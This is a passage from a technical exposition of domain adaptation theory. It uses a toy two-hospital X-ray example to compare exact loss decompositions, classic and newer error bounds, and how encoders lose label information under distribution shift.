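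Wu and colleagues offer another refinement, which groups the representation values and measures only how the frequencies of the groups change. As stated, it is false. If A and B form a single group, that group has probability 1 in both domains, so the distance is zero. The bound would then put the input-shift term at zero or below, but the term is 0.274. Their proof replaces the entropy at each value with one entropy for the whole group, which works if all the values in a group have the same source entropy. With that restriction the refinement is sound and useful, since it shows that moving probability among equally uncertain values adds nothing to this term.

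The effect of the input shift on the target risk depends on the label entropy in the source as well as on the distance. With the fine encoder, b2 holds 8% of X-rays in the source and 42% in the target, but it adds nothing to the input-shift term because its label is certain in the source. Wu and colleagues point out that a large distance may therefore leave the target risk unaffected if the source labels are certain everywhere. The distance between the source and target representations is 0.40 for both encoders, but the shift raises the risk by 0.274 bits with the coarse encoder and lowers it by 0.115 bits with the fine one.

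They suggest training encoders to keep the largest source entropy low, which requires only source labels. This seems hard when labels are noisy, because a single ambiguous value, however rare, can determine the maximum. Certainty can also increase the risk in the new domain if the labels change, as the KL term shows.

### When the old head is certain and wrong

*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) and *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) both define the KL divergence as infinite when a head gives probability zero to a label that occurs. Suppose the source hospital had never seen the implant b2. Every B case there would have disease, so the best source head would give disease a probability of 1 at B, and the source entropy at B would be zero. The log loss would be infinite in the target, where 70% of B cases are implants.

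The equality would still hold, but both sides would be infinite, so it wouldn't be useful. The error rate would stay at 0.44 because both heads predict disease at B.

Wu and colleagues use log loss and remark that the results extend easily to other losses. The three steps of the proof work for any loss. With error rate as the loss, the last column of the table gives 0.12 + 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.44, where 0.24 is the part that refitting removes. But this part is no longer a KL divergence. It stays at zero while the share of disease at B falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then grows, so it doesn't reflect the change until the majority label flips.

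### Representation values the source never produced

So far, every representation value in the target has also occurred in the source. The first version of the paper assumed this throughout, on the grounds that mixing a little Gaussian noise into the inputs of each domain makes every input possible in both. This makes the supports equal in theory, but a real source sample would still contain almost no labelled examples from the newly possible region.

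The second version drops the assumption and splits the input-shift term in two. The first part covers values of z in the source support, where the ratio w(z) = P_T(z)/P_S(z) is defined. It equals Σ P_S(z) [w(z) − 1] H_S(Y|z), and one can estimate it by reweighting source examples. The second part covers values of z that occur only in the target, and it equals Σ P_T(z) H_S(Y|z).

The split is helpful because reweighting can deal with the in-support part and can do nothing about the other. However, the out-of-support part contains H_S(Y|z) at values that never occur in the source, where there is no source label distribution to take the entropy of. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state the general problem as a lemma. A conditional probability is fixed only where its own domain has data, so its average over a domain with other support is arbitrary.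 (They repair the definition by comparing nearby points instead of identical ones.)

Suppose that 10% of the target hospital's X-rays show a device that never appears in the source data. The coarse encoder gives these X-rays their own value C, and all of them have label 1. The source data do not constrain the head's output at C.

| Head's probability of label 1 at C | Out-of-support part | Entropy change from C | KL from C | Total loss from C |
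|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.008 | −0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | −0.008 | 0.664 | 0.664 |

All three heads have the same source log loss, 0.423 bits, so each counts as the best source head. The out-of-support part is identical for the first and last heads, though one is nearly always right about the new device and the other is nearly always wrong. This part measures the head's uncertainty at C, which depends on how the network extrapolates. The equality holds in every row, but only once a head is chosen, and the source data give no reason to choose one over another.

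*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, had already analysed missing support under the assumption that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same in the new domain. Wu and colleagues consider its result the closest to theirs, and note that it gives an upper bound on the two parts that they separate exactly.

Estimates can also go wrong when the two domains' inputs barely overlap, even where the theory is well defined. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, tested scores computed by training a predictor in each domain and swapping them, which is essentially how one would estimate the KL term. As Oda moved the two input distributions apart without changing the labelling rule, the score rose from 0.001 to 0.346. The score rose because the swapped predictors were guessing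 where they had no training data, so it would be wrong to read the rise as a change in the labelling rule.

### Heads that are not the best source head

The equality describes the head f_S, but a head fitted to a finite sample differs from f_S and can have a lower target loss. For example, a head for the coarse encoder could output 0.95 at A, as f_S does, but 0.5 instead of 0.6 at B, where the label probabilities change between domains. Its source log loss is 0.429 bits, only 0.006 higher than that of f_S, while its target log loss is 0.715 bits, which is 0.088 lower.

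For an arbitrary head q, the floor identity gives a corrected equality. The target loss is the source floor H_S(Y|Z), plus the entropy-change and input-shift terms, plus the expected KL divergence from P_T(Y|z) to q in the target. The source floor replaces the source loss of q, which is higher by the expected KL divergence from P_S(Y|z) to q in the source.

Too few target labels also distort the estimated terms. The refitted head's risk is then higher than the lowest risk any head could reach on the representation, so the KL term looks too small and the entropy-change term too large. The hospital would therefore underestimate what a refit with more labels could achieve.

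### The shares depend on the order of the steps

The proof changes the frequencies first and the labels second. The reverse order, using a hybrid with source frequencies and target labels, would also give an exact total. The shares would differ, though, because B makes up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, and a change of labels at B matters more when B is common. Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage that their label terms use only target frequencies, so a shift in the representations does not affect them. This seems overstated, since the size of those terms depends on how common B is in the target.

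Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with this dependence by averaging over every order, a rule known as the Shapley value. With two causes, that means averaging the two orders. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the labels on a third, shared distribution, which gives most weight to values that are common in both domains. Its weight at z is proportional to P_S(z)P_T(z) / (P_S(z) + P_T(z)), or 0.64 at A and 0.36 at B in the toy case. Here is what each method makes of the 0.379 bits:

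| Method | Due to labels given Z | Due to frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (frequencies first) | 0.105 | 0.274 |
| Labels first | 0.035 | 0.344 |
| Average of both orders, as in Zhang and colleagues | 0.070 | 0.309 |
| Shared distribution, as in Cai and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.316 |
| Split by inputs X instead of Z | 0 | 0.379 |

The table includes the last row because the toy case is a pure input shift. The label share in the other rows comes only from the coarse encoder merging b1 and b2. So a large label term for a representation is not evidence that doctors in the new hospital label differently or that the disease looks different there.

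Similarly, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of generating data, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X, where the same predictor suffers exactly the same loss of performance. The loss comes from a change in X in the first case and a change in Y in the second. They conclude that attributing the loss requires some knowledge of how the data arise.

Oda's own method avoids the choice of order by measuring a different quantity. It pools equal numbers of examples from both domains and measures the mutual information, in bits, between an example's domain and its input and label together. By the chain rule, this equals the information the input gives about the domain plus the further information the label gives once the input is known. Two ordinary classifiers can estimate both parts. For the coarse representation, the method gives 0.125 bits for the input and 0.020 bits for the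 label.

These figures don't depend on any head, so they are more useful for detecting a change than for estimating its effect on the risk. The total can't exceed 1 bit, so the label part can't be large when the inputs already reveal the domain. Oda therefore treats a small label part as inconclusive when the inputs differ a lot between domains.

### What an exact split is good for

Predicting the target loss from the equality requires measuring its terms, and two of them need labelled target data. The hospital could use that data to measure the target loss directly, so a prediction is only useful when the data is missing, and it then has to rely on some assumption. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) call estimating target performance ill-posed when the target can differ arbitrarily from the source.

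A better argument for the equality is that it separates causes that need different repairs, which upper bounds tend to mix. Wu and colleagues show this by deriving a bound of the classic kind from their own terms. In this bound, the target loss is at most three times the source loss, plus the entropy-change and input-shift terms, plus the larger of two KL terms (the second has the domains swapped). For the coarse encoder, the bound is 1.649 bits. A head that always outputs one half has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound doesn't help decide whether to keep the encoder, refit the head or give up.

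Cai and colleagues tested whether a split of this kind leads to the right repair. Their method takes any fixed model and any loss. It trains a classifier to tell source from target examples, gives more weight to the examples that the classifier finds hard to place, and compares the model's losses on them. They trained a model on census data to predict who has a job:

- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education had 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The split put a substantial part of the drop on labels given the features. Adding education to the features raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
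- When the training data covered only people up to the age of 25, the drop came mainly from people unlike those in the training data. A model trained on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.
- When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues built these shifts, so they knew the answers in advance. Even so, in the first case a person had to guess that education was the missing feature. Their split also has one label term where the equality has two. It can show that the distribution of labels given the features has changed, but not how much of the resulting loss a refitted head would recover.

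Evidence from hospitals is more limited. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using 53 patients from four centres and seven annotators, and averaged over orders as Zhang and colleagues do. When the annotator changed, the split attributed 7.4 points of the change in overlap score to annotation and 1.6 to the scans. When the centre changed, it attributed 6.5 points to the scans and 2.6 to annotation. This is the pattern one would hope for, and it suggests standardising annotation in the first case and scanner output in the second. But the standard deviations of the two main effects, 8.9 and 9.1 points, were larger than the effects.

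Cai and colleagues also split the loss of an image classifier by its representation, as the equality does. They used satellite images from different years to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which pushes the representations of the two domains to be similar. Adversarial training reduced the loss from the shift in representations, as intended, but the loss from labels given the representation grew much larger, and accuracy in the target domain was no better.

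## Measuring the change in inputs and applying the classic bounds

Two terms in the exact equality need labelled target data, but the second hospital usually has only unlabelled X-rays. The classic bounds are meant for that situation. They limit the target error rate using the source error, a distance between domains that can be estimated from unlabelled data, and one further term that cannot. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a first version for heads on a fixed encoder in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), and gave the form that later work builds on in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

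### The bound and its proof

In this section a head h outputs a label, 0 or 1, and H is the class of heads under consideration, for example all linear ones. Write dis_S(h, h′) for the share of source representations on which two heads give different labels, and dis_T(h, h′) for the same share in the target. The *class-restricted distance* is the largest change in this share for any pair of heads:

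d_H = max over h, h′ in H of |dis_S(h, h′) − dis_T(h, h′)|

It is never larger than the total variation distance, because "these two heads disagree" is only one kind of event. (The 2010 paper calls it the HΔH-divergence, defines it as twice this quantity and halves it again in the bound.) The *joint error* is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single head in H can reach:

λ = min over h in H of [R_S(h) + R_T(h)]

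The bound then holds for every head h in H:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_H + λ

The proof compares h with h*, the head that reaches the joint error, and takes three steps.

1. If h mislabels an example, either h* mislabels it too or the two heads disagree on it. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of the distance, dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + d_H.
3. Two heads can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So dis_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

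Adding these up gives the bound, since R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = λ. The 2006 version measured the distance on the sets that a single head labels 1, but step 2 requires the sets on which two heads disagree, which the 2010 paper uses.

In the toy case, the heads are unrestricted, so the class-restricted distance equals the total variation distance, which is 0.40 for both encoders. The coarse encoder's source head predicts disease everywhere, whereas the encoder's h* predicts disease only at A, with an error of 0.16 in the source and 0.20 in the target, so λ is 0.36. For the fine encoder, h* is the source head, and λ is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

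| Upper limit on the target error | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| True target error of h | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| After step 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| After step 2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| After step 3 (the bound) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The bound is twice the true error for the coarse encoder and 25 times for the fine encoder. A coin flip has an error of 0.50, so neither bound is low enough to justify using these encoders in a hospital.

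The bound becomes loose at different steps for the two encoders. With the coarse encoder, most of the slack comes from step 1, which counts every disagreement with h* as a mistake by h, although h is right on 30% of the B cases in the target. With the fine encoder, h and h* are the same head, so they never disagree, but step 2 still adds 0.40.

### Why unlabelled samples can estimate the distance

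No method can reliably estimate total variation distance from samples of arbitrary continuous data. Two samples of representations will almost never share a value, so the event "equals one of the values in the source sample" covers the whole source sample and none of the target sample, even if both samples came from the same hospital.

Restricting the events to disagreements between heads in H avoids the problem if H is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear heads on n features it is n + 1. If v is the VC dimension and someone draws m unlabelled examples from each domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every head in H satisfies

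R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d̂_H + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

where d̂_H is the distance computed on the samples. No labels enter d̂_H, because whether two heads disagree on an X-ray doesn't depend on what the X-ray shows.

The square-root term shrinks slowly as m grows. Ben-David and colleagues had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product, described by 1,600 word features, so v was 1,601. With m = 5,500 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 9.3, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews per domain. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their experiments and used the theory as a guide to which quantities should matter.

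### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

Searching over all pairs of heads is impractical. Instead, one can train a classifier to tell which domain an example came from and convert its error into a distance, since the distance between domains is large when some classifier can distinguish them.

1. Run the frozen encoder on equal numbers of unlabelled source and target inputs.
2. Label each representation with the domain it came from, and hold out a test part, again split by patient.
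3. Train a classifier to predict the domain.
4. Measure its error rate e on the test part, and compute 1 − 2e.

The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it never makes a mistake. Papers often report twice this number, 2(1 − 2e), which is called the *A-distance* and runs from 0 to 2. For the coarse encoder, the best domain classifier predicts "source" at A and "target" at B. It misclassifies 20% of the source and 40% of the target, so e is 0.30 and the distance 1 − 2e is 0.40.

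In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tried this on a program that labels words with their grammatical role. The source was 100 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of each word and its context: the original 3 million binary features, a random projection of them to 200 dimensions, and *structural correspondence learning*, which also uses 200 dimensions but chooses them by how features co-occur with "pivot" features that are common in both domains.

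| Representation | Source training loss | A-distance (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The representation with a low loss and a low distance did best, as the theory suggests. But the sum of the two measured columns is much lower for the random projection than for the original features, even though the random projection made more than twice as many errors. The sum is only a rough stand-in for the bound, because the loss is not an error rate. The sum also leaves out the joint error, which is probably large for a random projection that blurs useful features together.

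The 2010 experiments were more encouraging. Classifiers were trained to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then tested on reviews of clothing. Errors were higher when the training products were further from clothing, as measured by the domain classifier. The distances were still useless as limits on the error, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half.

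#### When the domain classifier is too weak

For any domain classifier with error e, 1 − 2e is the difference in one event's probability between the two domains, so apart from sampling noise it is a lower limit on the total variation distance. The bound needs an upper limit on d_H, which Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge their linear domain classifier doesn't provide. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is also computationally intractable, so they minimised a smoother loss instead.

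Suppose an encoder outputs one number, which is near 0 for every source X-ray and near −1 or +1, equally often, for target X-rays. A domain classifier with a single threshold at best misclassifies half of the target X-rays, so its error e is 0.25 and the distance computed from it is 0.5. But two heads with thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5 disagree on every source X-ray and on no target X-ray, so d_H is 1. For linear heads, a network with two hidden units can represent any region on which two heads disagree, as noted in the 2010 paper, so the domain classifier should be at least that flexible.

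#### When the shift does not matter for the labels

A strong domain classifier has the opposite problem. Suppose the fine encoder also recorded the scanner's serial number. A domain classifier could use the number to separate the hospitals perfectly, so the distance would be 1 and the bound would not limit the target error, even though a head that ignored the number would still have a target error of 0.02.

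The distance of 1 is correct, though, for a class of heads that can use the number. Such a class includes a head that performs as well as the best one at the source hospital but reverses every answer on inputs from the new scanner, and the bound has to hold for that head too. Getting a smaller distance requires excluding such heads, for example by removing the number from their input.

Domains are often nearly separable in the features of modern encoders. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, measured A-distances of about 1.6 to 1.9, out of a maximum of 2, on the features of pretrained image networks. These distances correlated only weakly to moderately with target accuracy after adaptation. When nearly every pair of domains is nearly separable, A-distances vary too little to rank the pairs well.

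Diniz and colleagues also object that such distances are symmetric while transfer is not. In the toy case, the distance between the hospitals is 0.40 in both directions. With the coarse encoder, moving the first hospital's best head to the second raises its error from 0.12 to 0.44, while moving the second hospital's best head to the first lowers its error from 0.20 to 0.16.

Their alternative measures how much closer each unlabelled target example is to one source class than to any other. It finds the distance d₁ from the example to the nearest class centre and the distance d₂ to the next nearest, then averages (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over the target. This average correlated strongly with target accuracy on image benchmarks. However, the score is computed without checking whether the nearest class is the correct one, so a conditional label shift like the one at B would not lower it.

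### Losses other than the error rate

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance to other losses, for instance to predict the size of a lesion instead of its presence. Their *discrepancy distance* replaces the share of disagreements with the expected loss between two predictors' outputs:

disc_L = max over h, h′ in H of |E_S[L(h(Z), h′(Z))] − E_T[L(h(Z), h′(Z))]|

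When the loss is the error rate, this is the same as d_H. They show that one can estimate it from samples if the loss is bounded and the class is not too flexible.

They also proved a different bound for losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. If h_S and h_T are the best heads in H for each domain, then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + dis_S(h, h_S) + d_H + dis_S(h_S, h_T)

For other losses that qualify, disc_L replaces d_H, and the expected loss between two heads replaces dis_S. The proof passes from h to h_T in the target, changes domain, and then passes from h_T to h_S in the source. Unlike step 3 above, it never replaces a disagreement with a sum of errors. The resulting bound is 0.80 for the coarse encoder and 0.42 for the fine one.

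If the two domains are identical and h is the best head, the new bound equals h's error, while the older one is three times as large. Mansour and colleagues say that neither bound is always smaller. The new bound also contains the best target head and its error, which nobody can find without target labels.

Log loss fails both conditions on the loss, so the bound does not apply to the entropies of the previous sections. Squared error fails one of them, the triangle inequality, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. A different kind of result holds for squared error in kernel ridge regression, a method that penalises complicated predictors. If the best predictor for the target is in the class and the labelling rules agree on the source sample, training on the source instead of the target changes the loss at any point by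 at most an amount proportional to √(disc_L / penalty strength).

### Replacing the joint error by a difference in labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, considered the joint error too pessimistic, since it adds up errors from both domains, and usually too hard to compute. In their bound the last term measures how much the label probabilities themselves differ. Writing p_S(z) and p_T(z) for the probability that Y = 1 given z in each domain, and d for the distance,

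R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + min{ E_S|p_S(Z) − p_T(Z)|, E_T|p_S(Z) − p_T(Z)| }

The proof is short when d is the total variation distance. The error rate of h is the average of |h(Z) − p(Z)|, which lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over the source instead of the target therefore changes the result by at most d, so R_T(h) ≤ E_S|h(Z) − p_T(Z)| + d. Replacing p_T with p_S then adds at most E_S|p_S(Z) − p_T(Z)|. Doing the two steps in the other order gives the same bound with the last term averaged over the target, so the smaller of the two averages can be used.

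For the coarse encoder, the label probabilities differ by 0.3 at B and agree at A. The average difference is 0.06 with source frequencies and 0.18 with target frequencies. The bound uses the smaller average, so it is 0.12 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.58. For the fine encoder, the bound is 0.04 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.44.

Zhao and colleagues state the theorem with a class-restricted distance, but their proof applies that distance to the pair formed by h and a labelling function, so it needs the extra assumption that the labelling function belongs to the class. If H contains just two heads, "always disease" and "never disease", they disagree everywhere in both hospitals and the class-restricted distance is zero. The formula would then limit the target error of "always disease" on the coarse representation to 0.12 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.18, but the true error is 0.44. Using total variation instead avoids the problem,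 but it cannot be estimated well from samples. The joint-error bound still holds in this example, because with only those two heads λ rises to 0.56 and the limit is 0.68.

The 2010 paper had already opened with a bound of this form, using the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The doubling is unnecessary because an error rate lies between 0 and 1, and it would raise the two limits to 0.98 and 0.84. Ben-David and colleagues replaced this version because of the estimation problem. They expected the difference between labelling functions to be small in practice.

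The new last term compares p_S and p_T at the same z, so it has the support problem from the previous section, and computing it also requires target labels. When only the input frequencies change, p_S and p_T are the same function of the raw input, so the term is zero without an encoder, but it is 0.06 with the coarse encoder.

### The joint error depends on the encoder

The fine and coarse encoders both have a distance of 0.40, so the only quantity we can estimate from unlabelled data does not distinguish a target error of 0.02 from one of 0.44. The problem is clearer with a third, constant encoder, which maps every X-ray to the same value. Its best source head always predicts disease.

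| | Constant | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Joint error | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Joint-error bound | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Difference in labels | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Three-term bound of Zhao and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| True target error | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The constant encoder, which ignores the X-ray entirely, has the lowest sum of source error and distance, at 0.12 against 0.52 and 0.44 for the other two. Adding the joint error gives the fine encoder the lowest total. The bound of Zhao and colleagues is the same for the fine and constant encoders, because it still includes the full distance for the fine encoder.

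Wu and colleagues object that the joint error is the same for every encoder, which is right if H is the class of all predictors on the raw input. The distance then also has to come from the raw inputs, where it is 0.40 for every encoder, so the bound for the constant encoder is 0.12 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.58. If H contains only heads on one fixed encoder, both the distance and the joint error are computed for that encoder. Either choice of H is valid, as long as both terms use the same one. Taking the distance from the constant representation and the joint error from the raw inputs would give 0.12 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.18, well below the true error of 0.44.

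Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) state the trade-off in general terms in *Robust Domain Adaptation*. If one encoder allows every predictor that another allows, its distance is at least as large and its joint error is no larger, because the distance is a maximum over heads and the joint error is a minimum. Discarding information can therefore only lower the distance and raise the joint error, and without target labels we can't tell which change is larger. In one experiment on photographs of office objects, they used target labels to train an encoder for a small joint error. The classes formed clean clusters, but source and target images stayed separate within each cluster, so a small joint error does not require the domains to look alike.

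Many adaptation methods train the encoder to lower the source error and the distance, on the assumption that the joint error stays small. Ben-David and colleagues made this assumption openly in the 2006 paper. They noted that a labelling rule could match some head in the source and be far from every head in the target, but believed that realistic problems would not be like this if H was rich enough. The assumption is reasonable for product reviews, since words of praise are much the same for books and blenders. It is harder to defend once training can change the encoder. Zhao (not the author of the 2019 bound) warns in a 2026 monograph that training representations to match can lower the distance while raising the joint error. The constant encoder is the extreme case, and *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) likewise gives examples of classifiers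 that fail in the target despite a low distance.

Reweighting the source data can have the same effect without changing the encoder. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing weights for the source examples that make the distance to the target as small as possible. In the toy case, halving the weight of A and tripling that of B removes the distance for the coarse encoder. But the source error rises from 0.12 to 0.26 and the joint error from 0.36 to 0.58, so the bound only falls from 0.88 to 0.84. The best source head and its target error stay the same. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that reweighting can raise the joint error by an arbitrary amount, and that this can't be detected without target labels.

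### Comparing the bounds with the exact split

The exact split of the error rate for the coarse encoder is 0.12 from the source, 0.14 from the input shift and 0.18 from the change in labels, for a total of 0.44. The bound of Zhao and colleagues has the same structure, with 0.40 for the input shift and 0.06 for the change in labels.

The shift moved 40% of the X-rays from A to B, where the source head's error rate under the source labels is 0.35 higher, so the error rose by 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. The bound adds 0.40 because it covers the worst case, in which the head was always right on those X-rays before the shift and always wrong afterwards. With the fine encoder, the shift lowered the error by 0.02, but the bound still adds 0.40 because the distance measures how much the inputs changed, not whether the change raised or lowered the error.

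The joint error is less informative still, because it combines quantities that the exact split separates: label noise, the error caused by the information that the coarse encoder discarded when it merged b1 and b2, and the extra error from using one head for both domains when the label probabilities change. Label noise accounts for all of the fine encoder's joint error of 0.06. A joint error of 0.36 alone would not show whether to refit the head or replace the encoder.

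### A sharper bound with the same missing term

Stavropoulos recently removed the source error from the classic bound by asking for a different kind of head. The usual head makes as few source errors as possible. The new requirement is that for every head f in the class, h disagrees with f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong on source examples. Let s be the largest amount by which h misses this requirement for any f, which labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate. Then

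R_T(h) ≤ s + λ

The proof is the first step of the classic proof. The target error of h is at most R_T(h*) plus the disagreement between h and h*, and that disagreement is at most s + R_S(h*).

In the toy case, one suitable head guesses at random, predicting disease with the source probability of disease at each value. For the coarse encoder it predicts disease at B 60% of the time. Its s is 0.22, so the bound is 0.58, and its true target error is 0.36, better than the ordinary source head's 0.44. It pays for this with a source error of 0.17 instead of 0.12. For the fine encoder s is 0.38, the bound is 0.44 and the true error is 0.04, twice that of the ordinary head. (The two bounds equal those of Zhao and colleagues by coincidence.)

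These limits are tighter than 0.88 and 0.50, but they still contain λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Like the exact split, λ takes target labels to estimate, and Ben-David and colleagues remarked that anyone with enough of them to do so would not need to adapt a source classifier.

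## Checking whether the encoder dropped information the new domain needs

Because the coarse encoder merges b1 and b2, its error rate is higher than the fine encoder's by 0.08 in the source hospital and 0.18 in the target, even with the best head for each. Anyone planning to reuse an encoder would want to find such merges before they cause errors.

### How merging turns input shift into conditional label shift

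Suppose that only the input frequencies change, so each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. At a representation value z, the probability of disease in domain D is then an average over all the inputs that the encoder maps to z:

P_D(Y=1|z) = Σ P_D(x|z) · P(Y=1|x)

The weights P_D(x|z) are the shares of the inputs at z. At B, the mix of b1 and b2 changes from 60/40 to 30/70, so the probability of disease there falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

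Subtracting one average from the other limits the change:

|P_T(Y=1|z) − P_S(Y=1|z)| ≤ (total variation distance between the two mixes at z) × (range of P(Y=1|x) at z)

At B this is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is the actual change. A merge can do much harm to the label relation only if both factors are large. If the encoder had merged a with b1 instead, no shift in the mix could have changed the label probability by more than 0.05. If the second hospital had three times as many shadows as the first, with the same 60/40 mix, the probability at B would have stayed at 0.6, but the deficit would have risen from 0.194 to 0.583 bits. A large deficit therefore isn't evidence that the label relation has changed.

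*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* has the same averaging formula and concludes that the label relation is preserved under arbitrary input shifts only if the encoder is invertible. That is stricter than necessary for one fixed labelling rule, because an encoder can safely merge inputs with the same label probabilities. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) connects this safe case to *sufficiency*, the statistical term for a summary that loses nothing relevant to the quantity of interest. It also notes that just dropping some input variables can turn a pure input shift into one that changes the label relation too.

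### When the label relation has to be stable

A representation has a *stable label relation* if the label distribution given each value is the same in every domain considered. Three conditions together guarantee it for a source and a target:

- the labelling rule P(Y|X) is the same in both domains;
- the encoder's deficit is zero in both domains;
- every input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

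The proof takes one line of equalities. Zero deficit in a domain means that, for every input x that occurs there, P(Y|x) equals P(Y|φ(x)). Pick any value z that occurs in the target and any target input x that the encoder maps to z. By the support condition, x also occurs in the source, so

P_T(Y|z) = P_T(Y|x) = P_S(Y|x) = P_S(Y|z)

(For continuous inputs, the equalities hold except on a set of probability zero.)

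The target half of the deficit condition is redundant. If the source deficit is zero, all source inputs that the encoder maps to z have the same label probabilities. The target inputs mapped to z are among those source inputs, so the target deficit is also zero.

The support condition is essential. Suppose the first hospital sees b1 but never b2, and the second sees b2 but never b1. The coarse encoder then has no deficit in either hospital, because B determines the label in each. But B always means disease in the first hospital and never in the second, so the source head is wrong about every shadow in the target. Measuring the deficit within each hospital separately cannot reveal this. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath construct a similar failure from two projections of a square.

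### How much the deficit can grow

Real encoders usually discard a little label information, and a pure input shift can make the loss worse. The limit on its growth mentioned earlier, from Tavakoli and Bose, can be written with ρ, the largest value of P_T(x)/P_S(x) over all inputs:

target deficit ≤ ρ × source deficit

The proof uses the fact that the deficit is the extra log loss of the best head on Z compared with the best predictor on the raw input. Any other head has at least as much extra loss, so the target deficit is at most the source head's extra loss in the target. That extra loss is a sum over inputs, and moving from source to target frequencies multiplies each input's contribution by its target-to-source frequency ratio, which is at most ρ.

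In the toy case, the source head gives disease a probability of 0.6 at B. Its extra loss is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.737 bits on b1, log₂(1/0.4) = 1.322 bits on b2, and zero on a.

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Source deficit | 0.12 × 0.737 + 0.08 × 1.322 | 0.194 |
| True target deficit | 0.60 × 0.881 | 0.529 |
| Source head's extra loss in the target | 0.18 × 0.737 + 0.42 × 1.322 | 0.688 |
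| Bound | 5.25 × 0.194 | 1.02 |

The ratio of 5.25 comes from b2, which rose from 8% to 42% of X-rays. The bound applies the same ratio to b1, although b1 became only 1.5 times as common. This explains the increase from 0.688 to 1.02.

The increase from 0.529 to 0.688 bits is 0.159 bits, exactly the KL term in the earlier split, which is the extra loss from keeping the old head. The proof therefore bounds the deficit and this extra loss together, which is stronger than the stated result.

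The limit is useless here because the labels in the second hospital have only 0.990 bits of entropy, so no encoder could lose more than that. It becomes useful when the source deficit is tiny. With a source deficit of 0.01 bits and the same ratio, the coarse encoder could lose at most about 0.05 bits in the target. For real images, the ratio is harder to obtain than the source deficit. It is infinite if any kind of input occurs only in the target, and even a finite ratio is hard to estimate when a classifier can tell the domains apart almost perfectly.

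### Deficits in pooled data

Someone with labelled data from several domains may want one deficit for all of it. If domain s makes up a share w_s of the pool, Tavakoli and Bose show that

pooled deficit = Σ w_s × (deficit in domain s) + I(Y; domain | Z)

The last term is the information the domain adds about the label once Z is known. It is zero exactly when the label depends on Z in the same way in all the pooled domains.

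With equal numbers of X-rays from both hospitals, the average of the coarse encoder's two deficits is 0.361 bits and the pooled deficit is 0.382. The difference of 0.020 bits is the last term, the same quantity that Oda's method gave earlier for the labels. It is also the average extra loss from making all the domains share one head instead of giving each its own. The best shared head outputs 0.375 at B, which adds 0.030 bits of loss in the first hospital and 0.011 in the second.

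Tavakoli and Bose assume that the input reveals its domain, which is false in the toy case because the input a occurs in both hospitals. Their proof only needs the domain to add no information about the label once the input is known, which is also true under a pure input shift.

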